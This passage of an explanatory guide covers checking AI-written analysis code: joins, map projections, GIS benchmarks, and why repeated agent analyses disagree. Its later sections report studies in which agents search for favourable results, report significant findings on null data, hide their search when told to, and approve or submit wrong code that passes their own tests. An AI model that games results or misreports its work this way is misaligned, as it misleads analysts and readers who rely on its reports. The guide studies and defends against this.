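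District B has income figures for two years, so each of its two posts now appears twice. District C has no income figure, so both of its posts have disappeared. The two extra rows and the two lost rows cancel out, so comparing row counts doesn't reveal the problem. It shows up when counting distinct post IDs, because only four of the six posts are left.

A safer version chooses the year first and keeps every post:

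```python
income_2025 = income[income["year"] == 2025]

joined = posts.merge(income_2025, on="district",
                     how="left", validate="many_to_one")

print(len(joined), joined["id"].nunique())   # 6 and 6
print(joined["income"].isna().sum())         # 2
```

The setting `how="left"` keeps posts that have no matching income, and `validate="many_to_one"` stops the script with an error if any district appears twice in the income table.

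The last line shows that two posts have no income figure. Many regression functions drop such rows by default, so the analyst should find out why the figures are missing and report how many posts the regression leaves out.

### Matching the check to the error

| Error | Useful checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | After each filter, count the rows and list the dates and groups that remain. Compare the total with a figure from another source. |
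| Wrong transformation | Count rows, distinct IDs and missing values before and after each join. Check that the parts add up to the total. |
| Wrong calculation | Work a tiny case by hand. Run the script on simulated data with a known answer. |
| Wrong output | Compare the units, order and number of rows with the request. |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | Trace each reported number to code that ran and a file that it read. Search the script for typed-in values. |

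**Totals that must balance.** The positive, neutral and negative posts in a district should add up to all its labelled posts, and the district totals should add up to the total for the corpus. If the script removes duplicates, the removed and remaining posts should add up to the original number. Each check takes a line or two of code, and the script can stop with an error if one fails. These checks miss some mistakes, such as selecting the wrong year, because the totals still balance.

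**Missing values.** Both the number of missing values and their meaning matter. Some files use a number such as −99 for a missing income, and a script that treats it as a real income will calculate too low an average. In the DABStep fee table, an empty value doesn't mean that information is missing. The analyst should look up what these values mean in the data's documentation and include that in the request to the model.

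**A tiny case worked by hand** should include awkward situations, such as a district with no income or two posts with the same text. If a rule has a threshold, the case should include values on both sides of it. The faulty guardrail script gave the correct answer for the 70 kg worker, so a single case might not have exposed the fault, but a second case with a 45 kg worker would have.

The analyst runs the unchanged script on **simulated data** for which the correct answer is known. This can expose code that calculates the wrong quantity, such as the earlier regression in which a few large districts outweighed the rest.

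To test for that mistake, the analyst simulates ten poor districts. Nine have 100 posts each, of which 40% are negative, and the tenth has 9,100 posts, of which 20% are negative. In ten rich districts, 30% of posts are negative. Counting every district equally, the average for the poor districts is

$$\frac{9 \times 40\% + 20\%}{10} = 38\%$$

The correct answer is therefore that poor districts are 8 points more negative. A script that pools all the posts gets a different figure:

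$$\frac{900 \times 40\% + 9{,}100 \times 20\%}{10{,}000} = 21.8\%$$

The code would report that poor districts are about 8 points *less* negative. With real data, the analyst would have no known answer to check this against and could easily publish a result with the wrong sign.

Another person, or a different model, can check a script by writing the analysis independently from the question and the data, without seeing the first version. Comparing the two versions at several stages, such as the number of posts after filtering and the average for each district, shows where they differ. The cause may be a mistake in one script or two defensible ways to do the analysis. If the results match, a coding mistake is less likely, but both versions may still rest on the same misreading of the question.

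### Why a model's own tests can miss its mistakes

Many agents write tests for their own code and treat the job as finished when the tests pass. These tests can catch typing errors and crashes, but are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the request, because the agent bases both the code and the tests on the same interpretation.

In the join example, suppose a model treats the two income rows for district B as two separate places. It writes code that matches each post from district B to both rows, then a test that checks that two such posts become four rows. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

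*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found this weakness in ten coding agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked through series of 20 requests, each building on the code from earlier requests, while hidden tests checked their work. They often submitted wrong code after their own tests had passed, and those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. The tasks were general software development, but the reason for the failure applies equally to analysis code.

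Asking a model to review the finished code wasn't a good substitute for testing it. Cuadron and Gupta showed ten models equal numbers of correct and wrong implementations, and the models judged 53% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. Seven of the models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. In data analysis, Sourati and colleagues added a model to verify the work of their three strongest agents, and it approved 87% of the wrong answers.

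The expected answer in a test needs to come from outside the model, for example from a hand calculation, a published total or a simulation the analyst designed. The analyst should write it down before seeing the script's result, because people are tempted to accept a plausible number and then look for reasons to justify it.

Checking each step before asking for the next also helps. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, agents failed about twice as often when they had to build on code with an unnoticed mistake. Once an agent had repaired the mistake, later requests were no more likely to fail than if the code had been right from the start. With a message saying only that verification had failed, agents repaired between 28% and 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with between 8% and 30% without it. An analyst who finds only four distinct posts after joining six can tell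 the model so, which is more informative than saying that the result looks wrong.

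## Errors particular to code for maps and spatial data

Counting rows before and after a join also helps with maps, but it doesn't catch some spatial errors. For example, a script can keep all the posts and districts but measure the distances between them in the wrong unit.

### What the numbers in a map file mean

A map file stores places as numbers. The centre of Helsinki might appear as 24.94, 60.17 in one file and as 385,700, 6,672,000 in another. The coordinate reference system (CRS) is the rule that ties these numbers to positions on the Earth. *Managing Projections*, part of the guide to the Python map library GeoPandas, explains that without a CRS, shapes are just coordinates in an arbitrary space.

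The first pair is longitude and latitude in degrees. The second is a position in metres on Finland's national grid, a projected system, meaning one that represents part of the curved Earth on a flat plane. Each common CRS has a code, such as EPSG:4326 for latitude and longitude and EPSG:3067 for the Finnish grid.

Suppose one file gives the locations of posts in degrees and another gives district boundaries in Finnish grid coordinates. Code that matches posts to districts will compare a longitude such as 24.94 with grid values around 385,700 and find no matches. GeoPandas prints a warning but continues, so the resulting table shows zero posts in every district.

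GeoPandas has one command that labels a file with a coordinate reference system (CRS) and another that converts the coordinates. If the posts have longitudes and latitudes but no CRS, and the script labels them EPSG:3067 without converting them, GeoPandas no longer gives a warning that the files' CRSs differ. The posts from Helsinki then appear near the equator in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Leaving the CRS out doesn't stop the script either, because GeoPandas still performs geometry operations without one.

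Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. In Paris, the same latitude and longitude can mark points about 140 metres apart, depending on whether the CRS is the one GPS uses or an older European one. That could put a post in the wrong district.

### A 1 km circle drawn in degrees

To count the posts within 1 km of a hospital, a script usually draws a circle around the hospital, called a buffer, and counts the posts inside. The command takes a number without a unit and uses the unit of the CRS. At 60° north, roughly the latitude of Helsinki, one degree of latitude is about 111 km and one degree of longitude about 56 km. The "1 km" buffer can therefore have very different sizes:

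| Command and CRS | North–south radius | East–west radius |
|---|---|---|
| `buffer(1)`, degrees | 111 km | 56 km |
| `buffer(0.009)`, degrees | 1.0 km | 0.5 km |
| `buffer(1000)`, Web Mercator | 0.5 km | 0.5 km |
| `buffer(1000)`, Finnish grid | 1.0 km | 1.0 km |

The first mistake is easy to see on a map. The second, dividing 1 km by 111 to convert it to degrees, is more dangerous because the resulting count would look plausible. The buffer has half the correct area, so it would contain about half the posts if they were spread evenly.

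A projected coordinate reference system doesn't always use metres. One common system for New York City uses feet, so `buffer(1000)` extends only 305 metres.

### Areas four times too large

Web Mercator (EPSG:3857) is the projection behind most online street maps. It stretches the map more and more towards the poles. At latitude $\varphi$, it multiplies lengths by about $1/\cos\varphi$ and areas by the square of that:

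$$\frac{1}{\cos^2 60^\circ} = \frac{1}{0.5^2} = 4$$

In Web Mercator, a park of 10 km² at 60° north measures about 40 km². GeoPandas warns when code calculates areas in degrees, but not here, because Web Mercator is a projected system with metres as its unit.

The error also distorts comparisons between places. If an analyst calculates posts per square kilometre in Web Mercator, the result is too low by a factor of about 4.0 for Helsinki and about 1.7 for Madrid. If the two cities had equal densities, they would seem to differ by a factor of more than two. An equal-area projection avoids this, and for a single city a national grid is usually accurate enough.

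### Shapes, borders and grids

**Invalid shapes.** A polygon is invalid if its outline crosses itself. If a file lists the four corners of a square in the wrong order, the outline forms a bow tie, and software calculates its area as zero because the two halves cancel out. Some operations on such a shape stop with an error, while others return a wrong number.

Code can use the wrong overlap test. "Within" selects parks that lie entirely inside a district, while "intersects" also selects those that cross or touch its border. A request for "the parks in each district" could mean either. Reversing the test is more clearly a mistake. If the code counts points by checking whether the district is within each point, the count is always zero.

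A script that uses an "intersects" test to assign posts to districts will count a post twice if it lies exactly on the border between two districts. A "within" test counts that post in neither district, because it excludes points on the outline. This can affect many posts if a model gives them all the same coordinates and a border runs through that point.

**Mismatched grids.** A raster is a grid of cells, each holding a value such as an elevation or a number of residents. Suppose a script combines a population raster with 1 km cells and a land-use raster with 100 m cells. If it splits each large cell into 100 small ones and copies the large cell's full population into each, the total population becomes 100 times too large.

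Slope calculations can also go wrong when an elevation raster has horizontal coordinates in degrees and heights in metres. A hill that rises 10 metres over 100 metres has a slope of about 6°. If the software uses the horizontal distance in degrees, about 0.0009, as though it were in metres, it calculates a slope of almost 90°.

### Scoring code by its resemblance to an expert's

Three benchmarks test how well models write or carry out this kind of analysis, but their scores measure different things. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *GeoAnalystBench* from 50 tasks in tutorials and academic papers on geographic information systems (GIS), the software analysts use for map data. They tested six models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

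Each model wrote a list of steps and a Python script. The researchers checked whether the list was usable and compared its length and wording with an expert's. They scored the script with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the script resembles the expert's in wording, syntax and flow of data between variables.

GPT-4o-mini produced a usable list of steps 95% of the time and had the highest CodeBLEU score, 0.39 out of 1. The lowest was 0.27, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because the published component scores and weights give about 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, not 0.39.

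A script's resemblance to an expert's is a poor measure of whether its spatial result is right. Changing EPSG:3067 to EPSG:3857 alters only two digits of the script but makes areas at 60° north four times too large. A correct script that uses a different library can look very different from the expert's.

In one of the benchmark's examples, GPT-4o-mini and an expert listed similar steps for finding where car crashes cluster in Brevard County, Florida. The expert compared crash rates between stretches of road, but the model's code looked for clusters among the crash points and produced a very different map. A busy road can have many crashes but a low crash rate, so a cluster of crashes does not necessarily mean that the crash rate there is high.

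### Written rules and repairs

*GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) checks each script against a "contract", a set of written rules for its task. The contract lists the input files with their columns and coordinate reference system (CRS), the required output, the operations the script must use and the shortcuts it must avoid. For a count of bus stops near schools, for example, the rules could require a projected CRS and one row per school, including schools with no bus stops nearby. For walking times, the script must use the network of paths, because a straight line might cross a river.

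The system works like this:

1. The model receives the task and its rules, then writes a Python script.
2. Software inspects the script without running it. It looks for problems such as a buffer drawn before the script has chosen a projected CRS, a reversed overlap test or a column that doesn't exist.
3. The software runs the script and checks the output for missing columns, duplicate IDs, negative distances and shares outside 0 to 1.
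4. It checks that the script contains the operation the task needs, such as a spatial join.
5. If the script breaks a rule, the model receives its old code, a description of each problem, the line number or error message, and a suggested fix. It then writes a new version.
6. The process repeats until the script passes or reaches a limit on the number of repairs.

In one task, Kimi-K2.5 had to find paths that cross the area around water in Somerville, Massachusetts. Its script ran and saved a file, but never tested whether any paths crossed that area. The fourth step would catch this omission. With GeoContra, the model produced a script that passed after one repair.

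Xiao and colleagues generated 7,079 tasks from templates, using OpenStreetMap data for 15 areas in and around Boston. They ran two models on all the tasks and 11 open-weight models on 300 each. Without GeoContra, the models received the task and a description of the data but not the rules.

| | Ran, without GeoContra | Passed all checks, without | Ran, with GeoContra | Passed all checks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
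| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.9% | 47.6% | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94.7% | 57.7% | 97.6% | 81.5% |
| Average of 11 open-weight models | 33.3% | 18.3% | 61.7% | 44.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 wrote scripts that ran but broke a rule on 43% of tasks without GeoContra and 21% with it. For the 11 open-weight models, this share hardly changed, going from 15% without GeoContra to 17% with it. Those models improved mainly because more of their scripts ran.

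The results don't separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of seeing the rules. In a task about walking times to hospitals in Watertown, DeepSeek-V4 originally returned negative times, but once the prompt included the rules, its first script passed without repair. An analyst may therefore get some of the benefit just by writing the rules into the request.

The pass rates also don't measure accuracy, because Xiao and colleagues didn't compare every output with a correct one and used the same checks to guide the repairs and decide the final score. A script could pass with a wrong number if it broke none of the rules. For example, a rule that accepts any projected CRS would accept Web Mercator, which makes distances in Boston about 35% too long. Tasks about faulty or overlapping shapes were the main group that didn't improve.

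### Comparing the output itself

In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the file an agent produces with a reference file. They took 349 tasks from questions on GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for people who work with map data, and moved them to new places and datasets so that agents couldn't copy the published answers. To pass, an agent's numbers generally have to be within 0.01% of the reference, and the coordinate reference system (CRS), columns and type of shape must also be right.

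In a July 2026 test, six models each had the same 128 mapping tools and one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 32.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29.5%, GPT-5.4 22.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.3%. Stronger models had appeared by late 2026, so the best ones can probably solve more tasks than this.

Few of the failures produced an error message. Only 3% to 12% of tool calls returned an error, depending on the model. In one task, the agent had to turn a Dutch land-cover raster into polygons on the national grid. Claude Opus 4.6 made one tool call, which succeeded, but the polygons it submitted were in degrees instead of national grid coordinates. None of the six models solved this task.

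GIS experts had marked in advance which tasks contained common pitfalls. On average, the models solved 15% of the tasks marked for faulty shapes, which implies that they solved about 28% of the others. They solved 22% of the tasks marked for a possible CRS mismatch, which again implies about 28% of the others. They did no worse than average on tasks marked for missing raster values, unclear borders or mixed units. The experts had marked no pitfalls in the land-cover task.

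The strict scoring can also reject a defensible answer. One task asked for a point inside each San Francisco neighbourhood. DeepSeek-V4 Pro chose its points before converting the map to metres, while the reference solution converted it first. Both methods gave points inside the neighbourhoods, but the points differed, so the agent failed the task. Pothuri and colleagues also attribute about 14% of the failed runs they examined to tasks that every model failed in the same way, which suggests a problem with the tasks.

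Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions with direct access to the data, and three GIS experts traced them step by step. The experts found solutions that ran and gave plausible results but measured areas in degrees, calculated slopes from elevation data with coordinates in degrees, or measured shapes before repairing them. Even a strong model can make these mistakes, so the reliability of the reference files depends on the experts' checks.

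The three kinds of scoring would probably treat the same script quite differently:

| Script | Similar code | Written rules | Matching output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures areas in Web Mercator but otherwise copies the expert | High score | May pass | Fails |
| Gets the right answer by an unusual method | Low score | Passes if it uses the required operations | Passes |
| Uses straight lines instead of walking routes | May score well | Fails | Fails |
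| Chooses a different but acceptable point | May score well | Passes | Fails |

Newer benchmarks also differ in how they score answers. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026) applies eight fixed checks to 103 tasks. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) uses a language model to grade some answers, and acknowledges that a stricter grader would probably give lower scores.

### Assertions for a spatial script

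An assertion stops a script if a condition is false. These would catch most of the errors described here. The names are invented, and the analyst supplies the official area and the largest acceptable share of unmatched posts:

```python
# Both files have a CRS, and it is the same one
assert posts.crs is not None and districts.crs is not None
assert posts.crs == districts.crs

# The unit is metres, and the CRS is not Web Mercator
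assert districts.crs.axis_info[0].unit_name == "metre"
assert districts.crs.to_epsg() != 3857

# No district has an invalid outline
assert districts.is_valid.all()

# The total area is within 1% of a published figure
total_km2 = districts.area.sum() / 1_000_000
assert abs(total_km2 / official_km2 - 1) < 0.01

# Each post appears once, and few have no district
joined = posts.sjoin(districts, how="left", predicate="intersects")
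assert joined["post_id"].is_unique
assert joined["district_id"].isna().mean() <= max_unmatched

# Two rasters share a CRS, cell size, position and shape
assert raster_a.crs == raster_b.crs
assert raster_a.transform == raster_b.transform
assert raster_a.shape == raster_b.shape
```

If the uniqueness check fails because some posts lie on a border, the analyst needs a rule for assigning each of them to one district, such as choosing the district with the lowest ID.

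Comparing the map's total area with the official figure can catch a wrong coordinate reference system (CRS), a missing district or a unit error. Both areas have to include or exclude the same water, since about 70% of Helsinki's official area is water.

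## Why repeated analyses of the same data disagree

Two scripts can pass all these checks and still give different answers. Sometimes one contains an error that the checks missed. Often, though, the scripts differ because the question and the data left a decision open.

A mistake conflicts with the request, the data's documentation or the rules of arithmetic, as when a join counts some posts twice. A choice is defensible when none of these settles it. Suppose an analyst asks for the share of negative posts without saying whether to count reposts. One run keeps reposts and another drops them, so their shares differ even though neither script is wrong.

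### Human analysts disagree too

In a 2018 project led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

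Studying a single contentious question might exaggerate how much analysts disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes varied more, with only 34% falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

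Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher did not get results closer to the original ones. This counts against lack of skill as the main cause of disagreement, but only weakly, because most of the analysts rated themselves highly. Some of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes, since Aczel and colleagues list undiscovered errors among the possible sources of variation.

### One task, 480 attempts

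Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were 3,718 government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in 12 yearly files. The models had to write code that would:

1. combine the files;
2. identify reappointments;
3. calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year;
4. fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments;
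5. draw a chart.

The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3. Each model ran ten times with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different results, even at a temperature of zero. The regression slopes varied in size and direction. Most runs still showed no significant relationship, matching the human analyst's result, and only a few could have led to a different conclusion.

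The slopes fell into clusters, which is consistent with the scripts using a few distinct methods. Data preparation seems to be the main source of the disagreement. The scripts' output matched the human analyst's least often in steps 2 and 3, where the scripts identify and count reappointments.

Some scripts mistakenly left out whole files. Others differed in how they handled missing values. About 1.5% of the records, or 56 appointments, have no organisation listed. The pandas library drops such rows by default when it groups data, so a script can lose them without any code that explicitly removes them. Dropping these rows and keeping them as a separate group are both defensible, and the instructions didn't specify which to do.

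The instructions may have been ambiguous about reappointments as well. The model had to mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation had appeared before. But the original records already marked some reappointments, presumably including people first appointed before 2013. A script that kept those marks would produce a higher reappointment rate than one that replaced them. This could help explain why the models' rates were nearly always lower than the human analyst's when the two differed.

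### Why splitting the task stopped one model

Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when one prompt contained the whole task, and none when each step had its own prompt. With separate prompts, the model wrote five scripts, and each had to find the file saved by the previous one. The second script mishandled the file path every time, so the remaining steps never ran. With a single prompt, the model wrote one script, so file locations only had to be consistent within that script.

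The zero therefore reflects a failed handover between scripts. It doesn't show that the model couldn't do the analysis, or that working in steps is a bad idea. The model had no chance to read the error message and try again, as a coding agent would. An analyst who splits a task can avoid this failure by giving the exact path of each file and checking that the file exists before the next step.

### How far instructions can push the answer

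In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models run 4,946 complete analyses. The analyses covered three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and surveys of US voters. Each agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, so disagreement between runs could not come from measuring different quantities.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited every run by reading the full record, including the code and its output, and scoring 13 aspects of the work. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. About 67% of runs passed, but even these reached opposite conclusions, and in the voter surveys their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

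The agents worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one expressed doubt about the hypothesis and one expressed confidence in it. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support. The fifth told the agent to find maximum support by any means and to keep this out of its report.

The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the fifth set of instructions than under the doubtful set, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The doubtful and confident instructions had only modestly different effects.

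An audit pass is useful but limited evidence. The auditor was the same model as one of the analysts, so the two may miss the same errors. It also missed some reports that confused the direction of the result, although these were fewer than 1% of the total.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, seem at first to contradict these findings. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent analysed international survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, then another 20 times with a prompt that assigned it the belief that immigration does so and a preference for tougher immigration laws.

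Claude Code shifted towards including more countries and using simpler regressions, while Codex tended to add terms to its regressions, though none of these individual changes was statistically detectable. The average estimate stayed almost the same for both agents, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code declared support in five runs, up from two, and Codex in four, up from three.

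Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the verdicts. For Claude Code, the rise is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −8 to 38. The evidence that average estimates barely moved is stronger.

In a third prompt, the agents were told to choose the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two with the neutral prompt, while Codex did so in five, up from three. But Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, and the share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%.

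Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules, but that can't be the whole explanation. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant, compared with eight of 20 with the third prompt. Even if all 12 runs without a rule declared support with the third prompt, at least six of the eight with a rule did too. None of the 11 runs with a rule did so with the neutral prompt. Claude Code wrote its rules after reading the instruction to find support, so a rule is a better safeguard if the analyst writes it.

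### Why the findings differ

The two studies conflict much less than they appear to, because in both, a stated belief had a small effect and the large effects came from telling an agent to find support. Bertran and colleagues' gap of 34 to 66 points compares a sceptic with an agent told to get a particular answer.

The studies also measured different things. Bertran and colleagues recorded the main estimate each run reported. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the regressions in a run, about 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex. If an agent ran the same regressions but reported a more convenient one, that average wouldn't change.

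Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, looked at both stages. They studied the same immigration question with Claude Code, this time using the model Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent either a pro- or an anti-immigration belief and told it to be rigorous. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten regressions, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

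In this case, a belief alone did affect the results. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round and diverged over the next nine. The final choice widened the gap further, to 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

| Study | Instructions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Doubtful or confident | Modest difference in support |
| Bertran and colleagues | Doubtful, or ordered to maximise support | 34–66 points more support |
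| Alizadeh and colleagues | Neutral or anti-immigration | Average estimates almost unchanged |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Neutral, or told to choose supporting results | Claude Code: 2 to 18 runs of 20; Codex: 3 to 5 |
| Miao and colleagues | Pro- or anti-immigration | 72% of the human gap in reported estimates |

Averaging doesn't fully explain why Alizadeh and colleagues found so little effect from a stated belief, because in Miao and colleagues' test even the round averages for the two beliefs diverged. Three other differences may have contributed. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which is a larger contrast than one belief and a neutral prompt. They also required ten rounds of searching and used a different model. No study has varied these one at a time, so an analyst should assume that a stated belief could affect the result and leave it out of the prompt.

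Someone who reads only the final report is unlikely to spot the problem. Miao and colleagues collected 160 analyses on four questions, and 86% passed a review by another model. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40, and for 78% of these, most reviewers found no major error. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 others.

### Finding the choices that matter

A single choice can account for most of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents answer six questions about ten years of trading in a large US share fund. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents.

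Both answers can be right, because fewer shares may change hands while each costs more. The question simply hadn't fixed the estimand.

Models also tend to favour particular methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Sonnet 4.6 chose one standard measure, while every agent using Opus 4.6 chose another. Repeated runs of Opus alone would not have revealed that there was a choice of measure. Two models can also miss the same option. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams on a similar task had worked with relative changes. The wording of the task may have encouraged the agents to fit trend lines, but agreement between agents doesn't show that they covered all the defensible options.

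Finding the choices by hand is slow when there are hundreds of runs. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, which uses language models to extract decisions from scripts and reports and group the alternatives, while people check the uncertain cases. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses and 19 by human teams, and it found 317 points where analyses could differ. At 17 of these points, at least a quarter of the analyses had faced the decision and there was a real split in what they chose.

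The choice most closely linked to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which measure an estimate's uncertainty. This link is plausible because a different standard error can move a result across the significance threshold without changing the estimate. But these choices were not assigned at random, so the link may partly reflect other decisions that tend to accompany them. The total of 317 is also approximate, since repeating one stage on identical input gave totals between 281 and 317.

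About 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. This rate depends on which model reads the files, and in one comparison, switching models roughly doubled it. An analyst who wants to know what a run did therefore has to look at its code.

### Running an analysis several times

The evidence supports a fairly simple procedure:

1. Before the first run, write down the estimand, the exclusions, the treatment of missing values and the rule for the conclusion.
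2. Run the analysis several times in separate sessions, using models from at least two providers.
3. Remove runs with mistakes, applying the same checks to every run whatever its result. Report how many were removed and why.
4. Report all the remaining results.
5. Compare the scripts to find which choices separate the results.

The first step can remove a lot of variation. In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the two agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. When they had only the paper's description of its methods, the agents exactly matched at most about 1% of the coefficients, though they got the direction and significance right for 69% to 78%. When they also had the original code, they matched nearly all of them. The description omitted details such as how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income data.

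Results also stay fairly stable when agents have the original materials. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code worked through 54 papers three times, and its accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.5%.

The sessions should be separate because agents copy each other. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents without isolated workspaces found and used each other's output. When the researchers later showed agents the five top-rated reports, many changed their methods to match. For trading volume, 87% of the agents measuring it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached this way is little evidence of which method is better. Written reviews from other agents, without those reports, barely changed the spread.

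The number of runs depends on how rare a choice the analyst wants to catch. If a model takes a particular route in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a model takes a particular analysis route one time in five, the chance that it never takes that route is 33% in five runs, 11% in ten and about 4% in fourteen. More runs of the same model won't reveal a route that it never takes.

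Suppose ten runs estimate how much more negative posts are in poor districts than in rich ones. Six runs keep reposts and find a difference of 5 to 6 points, while four drop them and find 1 to 2 points. The average is about 4 points, which none of the runs found. Reporting both groups of results and the choice that separates them is more informative than reporting the average.

If the research question settles whether reposts belong in the analysis, the analyst can fix that choice and rerun the analyses. Otherwise, both results remain valid. Gao and Xiao describe a published paper whose conclusion held in 58% of the acceptable analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. Readers who know this can decide whether they accept the paper's definition.

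The spread between runs is not a confidence interval. All the runs use the same data, so a hundred runs don't make the sample any larger, and each estimate still needs its own margin of error. If eight runs out of ten support a hypothesis, that doesn't mean the hypothesis is 80% likely to be true, since the eight may agree only because they made the same choices in the analysis.

**Choosing a preferred run** undoes all of this, as does asking one agent to search for a good result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of runs, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single analysis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. The agents were free to choose what to test, so the rates should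 be lower for a narrow question.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction for an agent that has already searched. They run the agent again on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then compare the subsamples where that analysis looks at least as significant as it originally did with all the subsamples:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{how often the agent chooses it when it looks that significant}}{\text{how often the agent chooses it overall}}$$

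If the agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, $\lambda$ is about 1. If it is twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looks good, $\lambda$ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

In one application to the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis if the result was significant. This test is therefore needed even when an agent reports that it did not search for a result. The correction covers only the agent's choices, not those of an analyst who reads several reports, rewrites the prompt and keeps the version with the best result.

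## What can be checked when no reference answers exist

Repeating an analysis shows how much the result depends on the choices made in it, but not whether the underlying labels are right. Checking the labels takes a reference sample, which an analyst may not have, perhaps because few experts can label the texts. Analysts usually instead repeat the request, ask a second model, ask the model how confident it is, or have the model rebuild the text from its label. These checks can uncover mistakes but can't measure accuracy.

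### Repeating the request

Suppose a model labels the same post negative in seven runs and positive in three. If the post has one right label, at least three of the ten answers are wrong. If all ten runs say negative, they could all be right or all be wrong.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated answers were wrong. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course asked models from the GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times each. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Those consistent answers were right 52% of the time, only slightly more often than its most common answers across all the science questions (48%).

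Repetition was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini with instructions to reason step by step. Its most common answers were right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when they were steady.

These were older models answering hard questions, so their error rates don't carry over to sentiment labels. But the pattern matches the earlier test on news articles, where Gemma 3 27B was much more consistent than accurate. Ding also found that some of the consistency came from models preferring answer options in certain positions. An analyst should therefore change the order of the labels between runs, so that such a preference causes disagreement.

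### Asking a second model

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question about each post, and each is right 90% of the time. How much their agreement reveals depends on whether they make mistakes on the same posts:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 93.5% |

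The last row divides the first by the total share of agreed answers (81 ÷ 82 and 86 ÷ 92). When the models share errors, they agree more often, but their agreed answers are less accurate.

An analyst who saw 92% agreement and assumed independent errors would therefore be badly misled. If $a$ is each model's accuracy, the analyst would solve

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.92$$

and get an accuracy of about 95.8% instead of 90%. Agreed answers would seem to be 99.8% right.

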